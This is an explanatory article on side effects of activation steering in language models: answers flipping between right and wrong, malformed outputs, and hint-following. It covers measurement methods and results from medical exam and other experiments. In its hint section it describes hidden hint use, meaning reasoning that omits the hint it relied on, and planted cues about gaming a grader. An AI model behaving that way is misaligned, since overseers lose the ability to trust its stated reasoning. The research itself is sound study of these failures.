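# Side effects of activation steering on answer correctness: unwanted flips, malformed outputs and hint-following

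## What is activation steering, and what else can it do to an answer?

Activation steering changes a language model's behaviour without changing its weights. While the model produces text, the experimenter adds a fixed steering vector to the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally. Removing the vector restores the original behaviour. Researchers have used the technique to make models more or less sycophantic, to change how often they refuse requests, and to make them talk about weddings.

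A vector aimed at one behaviour can also change others. When a model is answering questions, three side effects matter most: a correct answer can become wrong, the response can come out unfinished or unreadable, and the model can rely more or less on a hint in the prompt. Most of the evidence comes from open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, partly because steering needs access to activations, which commercial interfaces generally do not give (Turner, Thiergart and colleagues, 2023, *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*). These models have between 4 and 30 billion parameters, so the numbers may not carry over to much larger systems.

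### The residual stream and the steering vector

The models discussed here are transformers, which split text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and process them through a stack of layers. At each token position, the model keeps a running vector, which is 4,096 numbers long in Llama 3.1 8B, for example. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this vector the residual stream. Each layer reads the stream, computes an update and adds it back, so the stream at any depth is the sum of the token's initial representation and all the updates so far. The model computes its next-token probabilities from the stream after the last layer.

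Whatever a layer adds stays in the residual stream unless a later layer removes it. The same is true of a vector that an experimenter adds, so all the later layers receive it along with the rest of the stream.

To find a useful vector, researchers usually compare examples. Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, started from questions with two possible answers, one showing the behaviour of interest and the other its opposite. They appended each answer letter in turn to the question, recorded the activations at the letter, and subtracted one average from the other:

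v = mean(h⁺) − mean(h⁻)

Here h⁺ stands for the activations on examples that show the behaviour and h⁻ for those on examples that show the opposite. The two prompts in a pair are identical except for the answer letter, so most of what they share cancels, and averaging over hundreds of pairs reduces the influence of any single question. The remaining direction should correspond to the behaviour, but it may also encode other things. If the letter A always marked the sycophantic answer, for example, the vector would partly encode "A". Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, randomised the letters for this reason, but still found that on many datasets their vectors worked better when the desired answer had one particular letter.

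Steering directions can also come from linear probes, direct optimisation or sparse autoencoders. A linear probe is a simple classifier that predicts some property from the activations. Liu (2026) used a probe's weights as one of several steering vectors in *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering*. Direct optimisation uses gradient descent to adjust the vector until the steered model gives high probability to a text the experimenter has chosen. Nguyen, Cox and colleagues (2026) used this method for two of their four kinds of vector in *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that breaks activations down into a large set of features, only a few of which are active at a time. *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects* (2026) steers by adding a single feature's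 direction.

### Layer, position and strength

Given a vector, the intervention is one addition:

x′ = x + αv

where x is the residual stream at some layer and token position, and α, the steering strength, is a number the experimenter picks. A negative α pushes the other way.

The size of the effect depends heavily on the layer where the vector is added. Panickssery and colleagues tried every layer and found the largest effects near layer 13 in the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 Chat and at layer 14 or 15 in the 13-billion-parameter version. When they added the layer-13 vector at other layers, the effect fell steeply from around layer 17. They guessed that by then the model has already used the relevant information, so changing it is too late to matter.

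Papers differ more in which token positions they steer. Turner and colleagues added their vector near the start of the prompt, and Tan and colleagues added theirs only at the last token position. Panickssery and colleagues steered every position after the prompt, and Nguyen and colleagues steered every token the model generates. In a long answer, steering every generated token means intervening hundreds of times rather than once, as a single-position method does. Panickssery and colleagues suspected that steering every position limits how strong the steering can be before the text deteriorates, and suggested steering fewer tokens.

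Readers can easily misjudge the strength of an intervention from α alone. Turner and colleagues mostly searched values between 3 and 20, Panickssery and colleagues stayed between about −2 and 2, and Nguyen and colleagues tried 2.5, 5 and 7.5. These values can't be used on their own to rank the interventions by strength, because the vectors differ in length and so do the activations they are added to. Activations also grow with depth. In GPT-2 XL, an older 48-layer model, the length of the residual stream increases by about 4.5% per layer, which compounds to roughly a factor of eight from the first layer to the last. A vector that overwhelms the activations in an early layer may therefore have little effect in a late one.

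Liu gives enough detail for a worked case. At α = 1.5, with a vector of length 1, the push came to about 17% of the length of the residual stream at layers 15 to 17 of Llama 3.1 8B. That puts the typical stream there at a length of about 9. In a model whose activations had length 90, the same α would amount to less than 2%. Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, therefore reports a relative strength alongside α:

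η = ‖αv‖ / r

where ‖αv‖ is the length of the added vector and r is the average length of the unsteered residual stream at that layer. An η of 0.17 can be compared across models in a way that α = 1.5 cannot. It is still only a measure of size. In Raj's control experiments the learned vectors moved the target behaviours much further than random vectors of equal length did, so two interventions with the same η can do very different things.

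### What can happen to one answer

Many models write out their reasoning, called the chain of thought, before giving a final answer. This gives steering more tokens to act on. It also lets an observer check how the model reached its answer, if the chain of thought mentions what actually led to the answer.

One way to test that is to plant a hint, which is text in the prompt that points to a particular answer, usually a wrong one. The experimenter then checks whether the model picks that answer and whether its reasoning mentions the hint. Some papers call the hint a cue. Nguyen and colleagues used four hints, all pointing to an incorrect option: an appeal to a Stanford professor's opinion, a block of metadata containing an answer, a hint about how to game the grader, and an ethically doubtful insider tip. Hidden hint use is when a model gives the hinted answer but its reasoning never mentions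 the hint.

For example, a model might be asked which planet goes round the Sun in the shortest time: (A) Venus, (B) Mercury, (C) Mars or (D) Earth. The answer is B, but the prompt includes a hint that a Stanford professor thinks it is C. The experimenter runs the model on this prompt, with the hint included, once without the steering vector and once with it.

| Answer without steering | Answer with steering | Outcome |
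|---|---|---|
| B | B | Same answer |
| D | B | Fix |
| C | B | Fix, away from the hinted option |
| B | D | Break |
| B | C | Break onto the hinted option |
| D | C | Wrong both times, but now on the hinted option |
| B | Text that loops and never reaches an answer | Break, through a malformed output |

A fix is a question that the model answers wrongly without steering and correctly with it. A break, or unwanted flip, is a question that the model answers correctly without steering but not with it, whether the steered answer is wrong or the output is malformed (the last row). A malformed output is a response from which no valid answer can be read because it is unfinished, repetitive, incoherent or in the wrong format. Steering can also produce a malformed output on a question that the model already answered wrongly. Accuracy then doesn't change, but the user gets no answer instead of a wrong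 one.

Hint-following can mean giving the hinted answer, here C, or, more strictly, giving C because of the hint. The table cannot establish the stricter sense, because some steering vectors push a model towards one option whatever the prompt contains. Liu found that 33 to 52% of steered answers to medical multiple-choice questions fell on a single option, although the questions had no planted hints. If the favoured option here were C, the fifth row would look like deference to the professor even though his hint had no effect. To distinguish this bias from deference, the experimenter also has to run the question without the hint.

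These side effects are different from a failure to produce the intended effect. If a vector is meant to make the model's reasoning mention hints, as it was for Nguyen and colleagues, and the steered reasoning still leaves the professor out, then steering has failed, whether or not the answer changed. Such failures are common. Tan and colleagues tested vectors on 40 datasets with two chat models, Llama 2 7B and Qwen 1.5 14B. For each input, they measured how much the model's preference for the target answer rose as they increased the steering strength. The response varied widely between inputs, which the dataset averages did not show. On several datasets, the preference fell for nearly half of the inputs.

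A steering vector can make correct answers wrong whether or not it has its intended effect. The distinction between intended effects and side effects disappears only when the vector is meant to change correctness itself. Liu's vectors were meant to correct wrong answers, so when they make a correct answer wrong, that is both damage and a failure of the method.

### How the early papers checked for damage

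The papers that established steering in 2023 and 2024 did look for harm to general ability. They looked for it mostly in averages.

Turner and colleagues built each vector from a single pair of prompts, such as "Love" and "Hate", and called the method activation addition. To check for side effects, they tested GPT-2 XL on ConceptNet, a set of 29,774 factual sentences to complete, with and without a vector that made it write about weddings. The vector made a negligible difference to how often the expected word appeared among the model's top guesses. Fluency did suffer in other experiments. When they steered OPT, another open model, away from toxic text, its disfluency score (lower is better) rose from 8.9 to 13.8, while Llama 3's rose from 6.3 to 6.7. They also wrote that they had not examined the method's effect on reasoning.

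*Inference-Time Intervention* (2023) aimed to make LLaMA models more truthful by shifting activations at a limited number of attention heads, the parts of a layer that move information between token positions. It again checked general ability using average scores, on the question sets Natural Questions and TriviaQA and on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects. The paper did address one side effect on individual answers. A model that answers every question with "I have no comment" makes no false statements but is unhelpful, so the paper weighed truthfulness against helpfulness.

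Contrastive activation addition, the method of Panickssery and colleagues, became the usual starting point for later work. They took ten questions from each MMLU subject, reduced each to two options, and reported the average probability that the model gave to the correct one. This was 0.63 without steering and ranged from 0.57 to 0.65 when they added or subtracted vectors for seven behaviours. They concluded that steering did not significantly affect performance. That may be a little generous, because guessing between two options would score about 0.50, so a fall from 0.63 to 0.57 removes nearly half of the model's margin over guessing.

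*Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (2026) still uses average accuracy on MMLU and TriviaQA to argue that capabilities survive steering. It reports changes typically below 5 percentage points, although two of the twelve largest changes it lists are 8.5 and 12.3 points.

The trouble with these checks is arithmetical. If every question is scored right or wrong,

change in accuracy = (fixes − breaks) / number of questions

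so 100 fixes and 100 breaks among 1,000 questions leave the average exactly where it was, even though one question in five has changed sides. Liu's experiments include a real case. In place of a fixed vector, Liu trained a small network to edit the activations, and accuracy on 1,273 medical questions rose by 2.8 points. Behind that gain were 140 fixes and 104 breaks. Accuracy also misses any move from one wrong option to another. When Liu re-ran three of the fixed-vector conditions and compared the answers one at a time, between 38 and 56% of them had changed.

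An average probability is an even less direct measure of the answers a user would see, because it can change without any answer flipping, or stay the same when several do. A test that reads off the probabilities of "A" and "B" also can't detect responses that loop or break off halfway, because the model doesn't write anything. These benchmarks contained no planted hints either, so a vector could have doubled a model's hint-following without changing any of the scores.

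## How are flips, malformed outputs and hint-following counted?

The experimenter runs every question both without steering (the baseline) and with it, changing nothing else, and marks each response as correct, wrong or unreadable (malformed). All the usual measures can be calculated from a table that counts the questions with each combination of baseline and steered marks.

The numbers below are invented to show the arithmetic. A model answers 200 questions with four options each, and without steering it gets 150 right and 50 wrong.

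| | Correct with steering | Wrong with steering | Unreadable with steering | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct at baseline | 130 | 15 | 5 | 150 |
| Wrong at baseline | 12 | 35 | 3 | 50 |
| Total | 142 | 50 | 8 | 200 |

Accuracy falls from 75% to 71%. Behind the fall are 20 breaks (15 wrong answers and 5 unreadable responses) and 12 fixes.

### Fix rate, break rate and net change

Two rates summarise the table, together with the change in accuracy, or net change:

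fix rate = fixes / questions wrong at baseline = 12/50 = 24%

break rate = breaks / questions correct at baseline = 20/150 = 13.3%

net change = (fixes − breaks) / all questions = (12 − 20)/200 = −4 percentage points

*Trajectory-Guided Steering* (Sakib, Zhu and Uzuner, 2026) defines the two rates this way for yes-or-no questions about clinical notes, and gives the net gain as the number of fixes minus the number of breaks.

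The fix rate in the example is well above the break rate, and yet accuracy fell. The two rates have different denominators, so comparing them directly is misleading. If a is the baseline accuracy, then

net change = (1 − a) × fix rate − a × break rate

At a baseline accuracy of 75%, each point of break rate cancels three points of fix rate, so with a fix rate of 24%, steering raises accuracy only if the break rate is below 8%. At a baseline of 95%, each point of break rate cancels nineteen points of fix rate. In one of Liu's medical experiments, steering corrected 32.0% of the wrong answers and damaged only 17.4% of the correct ones, but accuracy fell by 0.2 points because the model had started at about 65%.

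Papers differ in the totals they divide by. *Multilingual Idioms in Sentences and Conversations Across High-, Medium-, and Low-Resource Languages* (2026) reports "improvement flips" and "regression flips" as shares of the whole evaluation set, which in the invented example would be 6% and 10%. Nguyen and colleagues also use the full total when they count mentions of a hint in the model's reasoning. They subtract the number of responses that stopped mentioning the hint from the number that started to, then divide by all responses. They warn that their figures are not comparable with those of Occhipinti and colleagues, whose work they extend, because Occhipinti and colleagues count recoveries only among responses that left the hint out at baseline.

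### 52 breaks out of 264, or out of 93?

The choice of denominator matters more when a method steers the model on only some questions. Li and Li (2026), in *When Does Correction Become Repair?*, studied models that must decide whether to call a tool, ask the user for missing information, answer directly, or decline. A simple classifier, the router, reads the model's activations and triggers steering only when it detects a kind of error that the steering is meant to correct. Otherwise, the model's original decision stands.

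On Phi-3.5-mini, a 3.8-billion-parameter model, the intervention produced a net gain of 55 correct decisions on a test set of 548. The router fired on 200 decisions that were wrong at baseline. Of these, 107 became correct, 46 changed to a different wrong action and 47 did not change. The router also fired on 93 decisions that were already correct, and 52 of those were no longer correct after steering.

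Steering broke 52 of the 264 decisions that the model got right at baseline, a break rate of 19.7%. If we count only the 93 correct decisions that the router exposed to steering, the rate is 55.9%. The lower rate is the loss to expect when running the whole system on similar requests. The higher rate is a better measure of the risk of adding the vector to a correct decision, because it excludes the 171 correct decisions that were never steered. If the router fired more often, the lower rate would rise towards the higher one.

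The denominator can also determine whether a method passes a test. Li and Li allowed a break rate of up to 5% of all correct decisions. Gemma-2-9B met this limit, although steering broke 1 of the 11 correct decisions exposed to it, or 9.1%. Qwen3-8B had no breaks among 211 correct decisions, but the router exposed only 6 of them to steering. Zero breaks in 6 trials is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true break rate as high as 39%. Li and Li calculate that establishing a rate below 5% would take at least 59 exposed decisions without a break.

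Their results also show why it helps to record which response the model switches to. Suppose steering moves a model from calling a flight-search tool to asking the user for more information. This is a fix if the user forgot to give a departure city, and a break if the user had supplied everything. If the tools cannot serve the request at all, the model should have declined, so both responses are wrong. The number of correct answers changes by +1, −1 and 0 in these three cases. *The Necessity for Intervention Fidelity* describes a related problem in work on social bias, where steering fine-tuned models mainly suppressed outputs unrelated to the targeted stereotypes, and aggregate scores hid this.

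### What to do with unreadable responses

In the invented example, an experimenter might drop the 8 unreadable responses because they contain no answer to mark. Steered accuracy is then 142 out of 192, or 74%, and most of the four-point loss seems to disappear. Restricting the baseline to the same 192 questions is a little fairer and gives 75.5%, so the loss becomes 1.5 points. Either way, the count omits five of the twenty breaks, even though the model answered those questions correctly before steering.

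Counting unreadable responses as wrong avoids this. *Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA* (2026) computes ordinary accuracy on multiple-choice questions this way, keeping completed responses with no recognisable option in the denominator as errors. However, this method doesn't distinguish a fluent wrong answer from a page of repeated words, though the two probably call for different remedies.

Sakib and colleagues exclude a question if the baseline response is unreadable, and count an unreadable steered response as incorrect. Nguyen and colleagues also exclude questions based on the baseline, keeping only those on which the unsteered model, with the hint in the prompt, gives a coherent response. These exclusions make new damage easy to see, because the baseline has no unreadable responses. They also remove any question on which steering might make an unreadable response readable.

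A third approach is to count unreadable responses as a separate class, as in the table above. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) did this for short factual answers and found 121 invalid responses among 4,000 from a Qwen3.5 model, but none from the Llama or Gemma model. Dropping the invalid responses would have changed only the Qwen3.5 results.

Whether a response counts as malformed depends partly on the token limit the experimenter sets. The Qwen model sometimes began a block of reasoning where the format called for an answer. In those cases, the same paper raised its limit from 24 new tokens to 384 and counted the response as invalid only if the block was still open at the end. A strict limit can make a model seem to have lost ability. When Liu prompted an unsteered model to reason step by step but answer within 100 tokens, accuracy was 2.5%, and 90% of the responses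 could not be parsed. A steering vector that makes responses longer could cause the same failure, and rerunning the test with a higher limit would help distinguish this from a loss of knowledge.

Excluding responses does the most harm when steering determines which ones are excluded. *Beyond Bias Scores* (2026) examined a vector meant to reduce stereotyped answers to questions about social groups. The questions had an "unknown" option, which was correct only when the context left the answer open. On questions about religion whose context settled the answer, steering moved 83.2% of items to "unknown", and accuracy fell from 48.4% to 8.4%. A bias score that excludes the "unknown" answers can improve just because the model chooses "unknown" more often. These answers are not malformed, but the same selection occurs when a vector makes responses loop and the experimenter discards the looping ones.

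### Could the change be chance?

McNemar's test is the usual way to ask whether fixes and breaks differ by more than luck would explain. It uses only the questions whose correctness changed. In the example, 130 questions were correct both times and 38 were correct neither time, and these carry no information about which condition is better. That leaves 32. If steering had no net effect, each of the 32 would be equally likely to be a fix or a break, like the toss of a coin, so one would expect about 16 of each. The statistic measures how far the split departs from that:

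χ² = (breaks − fixes)² / (breaks + fixes) = (20 − 12)² / 32 = 2

A value above 3.84 would arise by chance less than 5% of the time. A value of 2 or more would arise about 16% of the time, which is too often to rule out chance. Some researchers subtract 1 from the difference before squaring it, a continuity correction that makes the test slightly stricter. *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models* (2026) uses this version, which would give 1.5 for the invented example. For small counts, one can compute the coin-toss probability exactly. *Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis* (2026) works through a case with 8 fixes and 1 break among 20 problems, where the two-sided probability is about 4%, compared with about 22% for the invented example.

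The same net loss is stronger evidence of a real effect when fewer answers flip in total. If the four-point fall had come from 8 breaks and no fixes, the statistic would have been 8, and chance would be a poor explanation.

A result that could be chance does not show that steering did no harm. The 95% confidence interval for the change in the example runs from a loss of about 9.5 points to a gain of about 1.5, so a serious loss is still quite possible. With 400 questions and the same rates, the statistic would be 4, just past the threshold. An equivalence test is better suited to showing that a change is small. Liu set a margin of 2.5 points in advance and, for one kind of vector, rejected a net change in accuracy larger than that in either direction (p = 0.039). The ordinary test alone would have been weak evidence, because Liu estimated that it had only about a 20% chance of detecting a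 real effect of that size.

Experimenters also tend to try many layers and strengths. Liu tested 29 configurations of fixed steering. Even if none of them had any effect, we would expect one or two to pass a significance test at the 5% level. A single favourable result from a sweep is therefore weak evidence unless the analysis corrects for the number of configurations tested. None of Liu's apparent improvements remained significant after this correction.

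### How many answers would have flipped anyway?

McNemar's statistic is zero whenever fixes equal breaks, however many there are of each. It can detect a net effect, but to find out how many of the flips steering caused, the experimenter has to run the unsteered model again.

Language models usually choose each token at random from a probability distribution, so the same model can answer the same question differently each time. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, calls this prediction noise and distinguishes it from data noise, which comes from the particular set of questions tested. Suppose the model answers a question correctly with probability p on each run. Then two unsteered runs produce a break (right, then wrong) on that question with probability p(1 − p), and a fix (wrong, then right) with the same probability. Prediction noise therefore inflates both the fix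 rate and the break rate but leaves the expected net change at zero.

In the invented example, suppose the model has a 50% chance of getting each of 40 questions right and always answers the other 160 the same way. A second unsteered run would then show about 10 fixes and 10 breaks. The 12 fixes under steering are therefore close to what chance alone would produce, and perhaps half of the 20 breaks would have happened without steering. A break rate should be compared with that of an unsteered rerun, because comparing it with zero exaggerates the damage.

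This noise can be substantial even at a low temperature. Liu used a temperature of 0.1, which makes the model choose the most probable token almost every time, but the accuracy of unsteered Llama 3.1 8B still ranged from 64.0% to 67.4% between runs on the same 1,273 questions. Liu estimates that the top token typically has a probability above 99.9%. Responses could be up to 600 tokens long, and at 99.9% per token, a response of that length would be identical on a rerun only about 55% of the time (0.999^600 ≈ 0.55). Liu sensibly compared each steered run with its own baseline, but the 32% of errors corrected and 17% of correct answers damaged still include changes that would have occurred on a rerun without steering.

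Averaging over several runs per question reduces prediction noise. According to Wang, two models that each solve about half of the 164 programming problems in HumanEval must differ by about 11 points for the difference to be statistically significant without pairing. Pairing results by problem lowers this threshold to 8 points, and also averaging over repeated runs lowers it to between 2 and 4. Averaging does not reduce data noise, which can only be reduced by adding more questions.

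Another option is greedy decoding, in which the model always takes the most probable token. This removes the sampling, but Wang points out that it can also change the average score, so the result may not describe how the model behaves when it samples. Even with greedy decoding, other parts of the setup may differ between runs. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) used different software for steering than for the original responses, so it includes a run with the steering strength set to zero. Any difference between that run and the original responses comes from the setup, not the vector.

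### Would any vector of that size do the same?

A large enough push in an arbitrary direction can also disturb a model's answers. To test whether the direction matters, experimenters add random vectors of the same length at the same place. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026), for example, compares its steering direction with random directions perpendicular to it. If answers flipped only because steering pushed the activations outside their normal range, both kinds of direction should flip answers at similar rates.

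Li and Li's results show how much this control can change the interpretation. On Phi-3.5-mini, the net gain of 55 compares with 14 for a random vector and 14 for the steering vector with its sign reversed. On Mistral 7B, steering produced a net gain of 12, less than the average of 29 for random vectors. On Llama 3.1 8B, 5 of 20 random vectors did at least as well as the steering vector.

Comparing a steering vector with a single random vector is not enough, because random vectors differ a good deal. On Qwen2.5-7B, ten random vectors had an average net gain of about 25 and a maximum of 50, compared with 79 for the steering vector. In their later experiments, Li and Li used 59 random vectors for each model. None matched the steering vector, which gives a p-value of 1/60, or 0.017, the smallest possible with 59 comparisons. *Stale-Document Poisoning* (2026) tried to steer models back to answers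 that an outdated document had displaced. Its learned direction, however, did not beat the 95th percentile of 20 random directions at any strength. An older run in the same paper had restored up to 27% of answers, but it used only one random vector for comparison, and the paper treats it as exploratory.

Most of these comparisons concern the benefit of steering, but the same control applies to the damage. If random vectors break as many answers as the steering vector does, the size of the push probably causes the damage, and a weaker push may help. If they break far fewer, the direction itself interferes with something the model uses to answer. Liu found an example of the second case with a related intervention, which removes a direction from the activations instead of adding one. On 300 questions, removing the direction associated with one type of reasoning failure lowered accuracy by 3.9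 points, while removing any one of ten random directions changed it by −2.0 to +3.3 points.

### When does a flip count as following the hint?

Suppose that every prompt in the invented example contained a hint pointing to a wrong option, in both runs. Of the 15 correct answers that became wrong, 9 changed to the hinted option, compared with the 5 expected if they were spread evenly over the three wrong options. Chance alone would produce 9 or more only about 3% of the time, so steering at first appears to have made the model more deferential.

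This has two problems. Wrong options are seldom equally likely, and the experimenter may have pointed the hint at the one the model was most likely to choose anyway. The count also includes only answers that moved onto the hinted option, not those that moved off it. Suppose that 30 of the 50 baseline errors were already on the hinted option, and that steering moved 9 of them off it and no other errors onto it. The 9 counted answers that moved onto it would bring the total back to 30 (30 − 9 + 9), so hint-following would not have changed.

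A better design has four runs, with and without steering and with and without the hint. Let H be the share of all questions on which the model gives the hinted answer (in the runs without a hint, the answer that the hint would have pointed to). The effect of steering on hint-following is then

(H with steering and hint − H with steering only) − (H with hint only − H with neither)

The first bracket measures how much the hint raises H for the steered model, and the second measures the same for the unsteered model. If an option is popular for other reasons, H is higher both with and without the hint, so the effect of that popularity largely cancels.

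Nguyen and colleagues used a simpler measure. They counted a hint as used whenever a second language model extracted the hinted option as the final answer, and they included questions regardless of what the model would have answered without the hint. The hinted option accounted for 76 to 87% of all errors, compared with the 33% expected if errors were spread evenly over three wrong options. This is good evidence that the hints caused many of the wrong answers, but it doesn't show which ones. They acknowledge that the measure also misses cases where the hint influenced the model but the model chose another option. They calculated the rate of hidden hint use as a share of the hinted answers only, so any mistakes in identifying those answers also affect the rate.

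### Flips that follow the letter

The runs without a hint can show that a vector favours option C, but not whether it favours the letter or the option's content.

In *What Does Activation Steering Control?*, Gao, Peng and colleagues (2026) directly tested whether steering vectors push towards an answer's meaning or its letter. They used NormBank, a collection of everyday situations in which a given behaviour is taboo, normal or expected. They built their vectors from prompts where A meant taboo, B normal and C expected. They then kept the vector, layer and strength fixed and changed only the labels, so that A might mean expected, B taboo and C normal. A vector that pushes towards the meaning "expected" should now favour A, while one that pushes towards the letter should still favour C.

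On average over four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, steering shifted scores more towards the original answer letters than towards their original meanings. The shift is the change in the target answer's score relative to the alternative, after subtracting the effect of random vectors of equal length. It was 4.63 with the original labels. Under the five other labellings, it ranged from 3.00 to 4.13 towards the original letters and from −0.97 to 2.18 towards the original meanings. The scores are log-likelihoods, so where each option is a single token, a shift of 3 multiplies the odds of one letter against another by about 20. The shifts don't measure how many answers flipped, which also depends on how strongly the model preferred its answer before steering.

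In the original prompts C was also the third row, so Gao and colleagues shuffled the rows separately from the letters. The effect followed the letter more than the row in all four models. A weaker effect carried over to the corresponding symbol when they replaced A, B and C with X, Y and Z or with 1, 2 and 3. Much of the effect seems to come from where they recorded the activations. When they took the vector from the end of the scenario, before the model had seen the answer options, the letter's effect fell by 98%.

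There were exceptions to this result. In the test with shuffled rows, Qwen2.5-7B followed meaning more than letters. The models also did so on average on Social Chemistry 101, a set of actions labelled bad, ok or good. However, Gao and colleagues steered at middle layers in that experiment, and the letters also had little effect at middle layers on NormBank, so the layer as well as the data may have contributed to the difference.

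Tan and colleagues found that balancing the letters when building the vector doesn't reliably solve the problem. They call the remaining bias steerability bias. The favoured letter differed between datasets, and the bias also generally favoured "Yes" over "No". It is separate from the unsteered model's preference for one option because it concerns how far steering moves that preference. Correcting the unsteered model's scores therefore doesn't remove it.

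The experimenter can check for a bias toward a particular letter by repeating both runs with the same options under different letters. In the invented example, if the 9 answers on the hinted option stay on C after the change, they probably came from a bias toward that letter, but if they move with the option's text to its new letter, they did not.

Even a careful count on lettered options may not reflect what happens when the model writes freely. Gao and colleagues re-created the published sycophancy vectors for two Llama 2 models. Steering towards sycophancy slightly lowered the score of the sycophantic answer on the original two-option questions, but it made the models clearly more sycophantic in open-ended responses to the published prompts.

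## How often does steering turn correct answers into wrong ones?

In most experiments that count both, steering turns about as many correct answers wrong as wrong answers right, and strong steering breaks many more than it fixes. The rates vary widely. On medical exam questions, vectors that left accuracy almost unchanged still broke about one correct answer in six. In a tiny model trained on arithmetic puzzles, steering flipped about 4% of answers. In three reasoning models of 32 billion parameters, mild steering flipped hardly more answers than rerunning the model without steering.

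Steering was meant to make answers more accurate in the medical and arithmetic experiments, so correct answers that become wrong are more surprising there than they would be with a vector meant to change a model's tone.

### 1,273 medical exam questions

Liu tried to use steering to correct a promising kind of error, wrong answers to questions the model usually gets right. Llama 3.1 8B answered about 10,000 training questions from MedQA, a collection of multiple-choice medical exam questions, ten times each. Liu labels a wrong response "overthinking" if the model answered the same question correctly at least six times out of ten, without claiming that overthinking caused the error. These made up 31% of all wrong responses. The model can evidently answer these questions, and on the test set a majority vote over ten attempts raised overall accuracy by 7.4 points. Another language model sorted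 most of the other wrong responses into factual mistakes and faulty logic.

By the end of a response, a linear probe on the activations could distinguish correct responses from overthinking with 81.5% accuracy. For each kind of error, Liu subtracted the average activation on those errors from the average on correct responses and scaled the result to length 1. Adding this vector should push the model towards whatever distinguishes its correct responses from those errors.

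Liu applied the vectors in two main ways. The mode-specific intervention adds the vector that matches the kind of error the current activations most resemble. The shared intervention adds the component common to all three vectors, whatever the question. The table gives results on the 1,273 test questions for these and for two interventions that do not add a fixed vector.

| Intervention | Fixes | Breaks | Fix rate | Break rate | Net change (points) |
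|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mode-specific vector, one layer | 142 | 144 | 32.0% | 17.4% | −0.2 |
| Mode-specific vectors, five layers | 161 | 182 | 35.5% | 22.2% | −1.6 |
| Shared vector, one layer | 125 | 279 | 28.2% | 33.7% | −12.1 |
| Removing the overthinking direction | 131 | 177 | 31.3% | 20.7% | −3.6 |
| Small learned network | 140 | 104 | 33.1% | 12.2% | +2.8 |

(The counts in the first three rows follow from the published percentages and could be off by one or two. For the learned network, the percentages follow from the published counts.)

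With the mode-specific vector at one layer, about 286 questions moved between right and wrong, and the number of correct answers fell by two. The interventions have similar fix rates, between 28% and 36%, but their break rates range from 12% to 34%, so they differ mainly in how often they make correct answers wrong. The shared vector, which lowered accuracy by 12.1 points, has nearly as good a fix rate as the network that raised accuracy by 2.8 points.

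Fixed steering on Llama lowered accuracy by 3.0 to 12.1 points in seven of 29 configurations, and each drop was significant when tested alone. No configuration raised accuracy significantly. In the other 22, accuracy changed by between −2.6 and +1.8 points, which chance could explain. Liu summarised all 29 as roughly no change, which fits most of them. But while chance might produce one or two significant results in 29 tests, it is unlikely to produce seven in the same direction. Six of the seven configurations steered every question along a general correctness direction. The seventh used an overthinking probe at α = 3.0 and lost 3.8 points. At α = 1.5, the same probe had gained 1.5 points, which is within chance.

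Accuracy also fell in the reruns where 38 to 56% of answers changed. Steering with either the shared vector or a vector specific to overthinking turned between 2 and 3.6 correct answers wrong for every wrong answer it corrected. These reruns are separate from the results where accuracy barely changed, so together they don't show that half the answers changed while accuracy stayed the same.

Some of these breaks are sampling noise, but Liu doesn't report how many answers flip between two unsteered runs. The learned network produced 104 breaks with the same sampling settings, so noise presumably caused no more than roughly that many for each vector. If so, the mode-specific vector itself caused at least about 40 breaks and the shared vector at least about 175.

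A bug in the steering code probably doesn't explain the lack of improvement. Liu used the same code to steer the model towards refusing requests, and refusals on 50 borderline prompts rose from 4 to 9.

The results on other data are similar, except that the shared vector did not harm accuracy in a second model, Qwen2.5-7B. On 300 science and mathematics questions from MMLU, the mode-specific vector left Llama's accuracy unchanged and the shared vector lowered it by 7.0 points. On the medical questions with Qwen, nine configurations changed accuracy by between −0.9 and +0.8 points. In the three for which Liu gives flip rates, steering again flipped many answers both ways, correcting 18 to 22% of wrong answers and making 12 to 13% of correct ones wrong. The shared vector's different effect on Qwen may reflect a real difference between the models, or the push may have been weaker relative to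 Qwen's activations, since the figure of 17% of the residual stream's length applies to Llama.

The loss from removing the overthinking direction is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.010). It is consistent with the smaller comparison, on 300 questions, where removing random directions caused less loss.

Only the learned network helped. Liu trained it to move the activations of overthinking errors towards the average correct activation, with a penalty for altering activations that were already correct. That penalty may explain why the network turned only 12% of correct answers into wrong ones. It also changed fewer answers overall (25%) and did not favour any letter. The p-value of 0.025 is only modest evidence of a gain, since the study ran dozens of tests.

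Prompting can also turn correct answers into wrong ones. When Liu asked the unsteered model to criticise and revise its own answers, it corrected 133 wrong answers but made 208 correct ones wrong, lowering accuracy by 5.9 points. Many of the model's answers to these questions are easy to change with either a prompt or a steering vector.

### A model small enough to search thoroughly

A better vector may exist at a layer or token position that Liu did not try. Checking every combination of layer and position in a model with billions of parameters would take a lot of compute, because each one needs its own set of newly generated responses. Nwadike, Zuhri and colleagues (2026), in *On Reasoning Correctness Directions*, therefore trained a model of only 3 million parameters on a single task, which they call ChainSearch.

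ChainSearch is based on the numbers round of the television game Countdown. The player gets six numbers and must combine them with arithmetic to reach a target. For example, with 3, 6, 10, 10, 50 and 75 and a target of 425, the player can multiply 10 by 50 and subtract 75. The model writes out each move and the numbers that remain. When a sequence of moves fails, it writes a special word, BACK, and returns to an earlier position. At the end it writes the complete expression.

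This gives two exact measures of correctness: whether the target is still reachable from the current position without going back, and whether the final expression is right. The two can differ because a model can take a bad step and then recover. Medical questions have no comparable way to grade every step.

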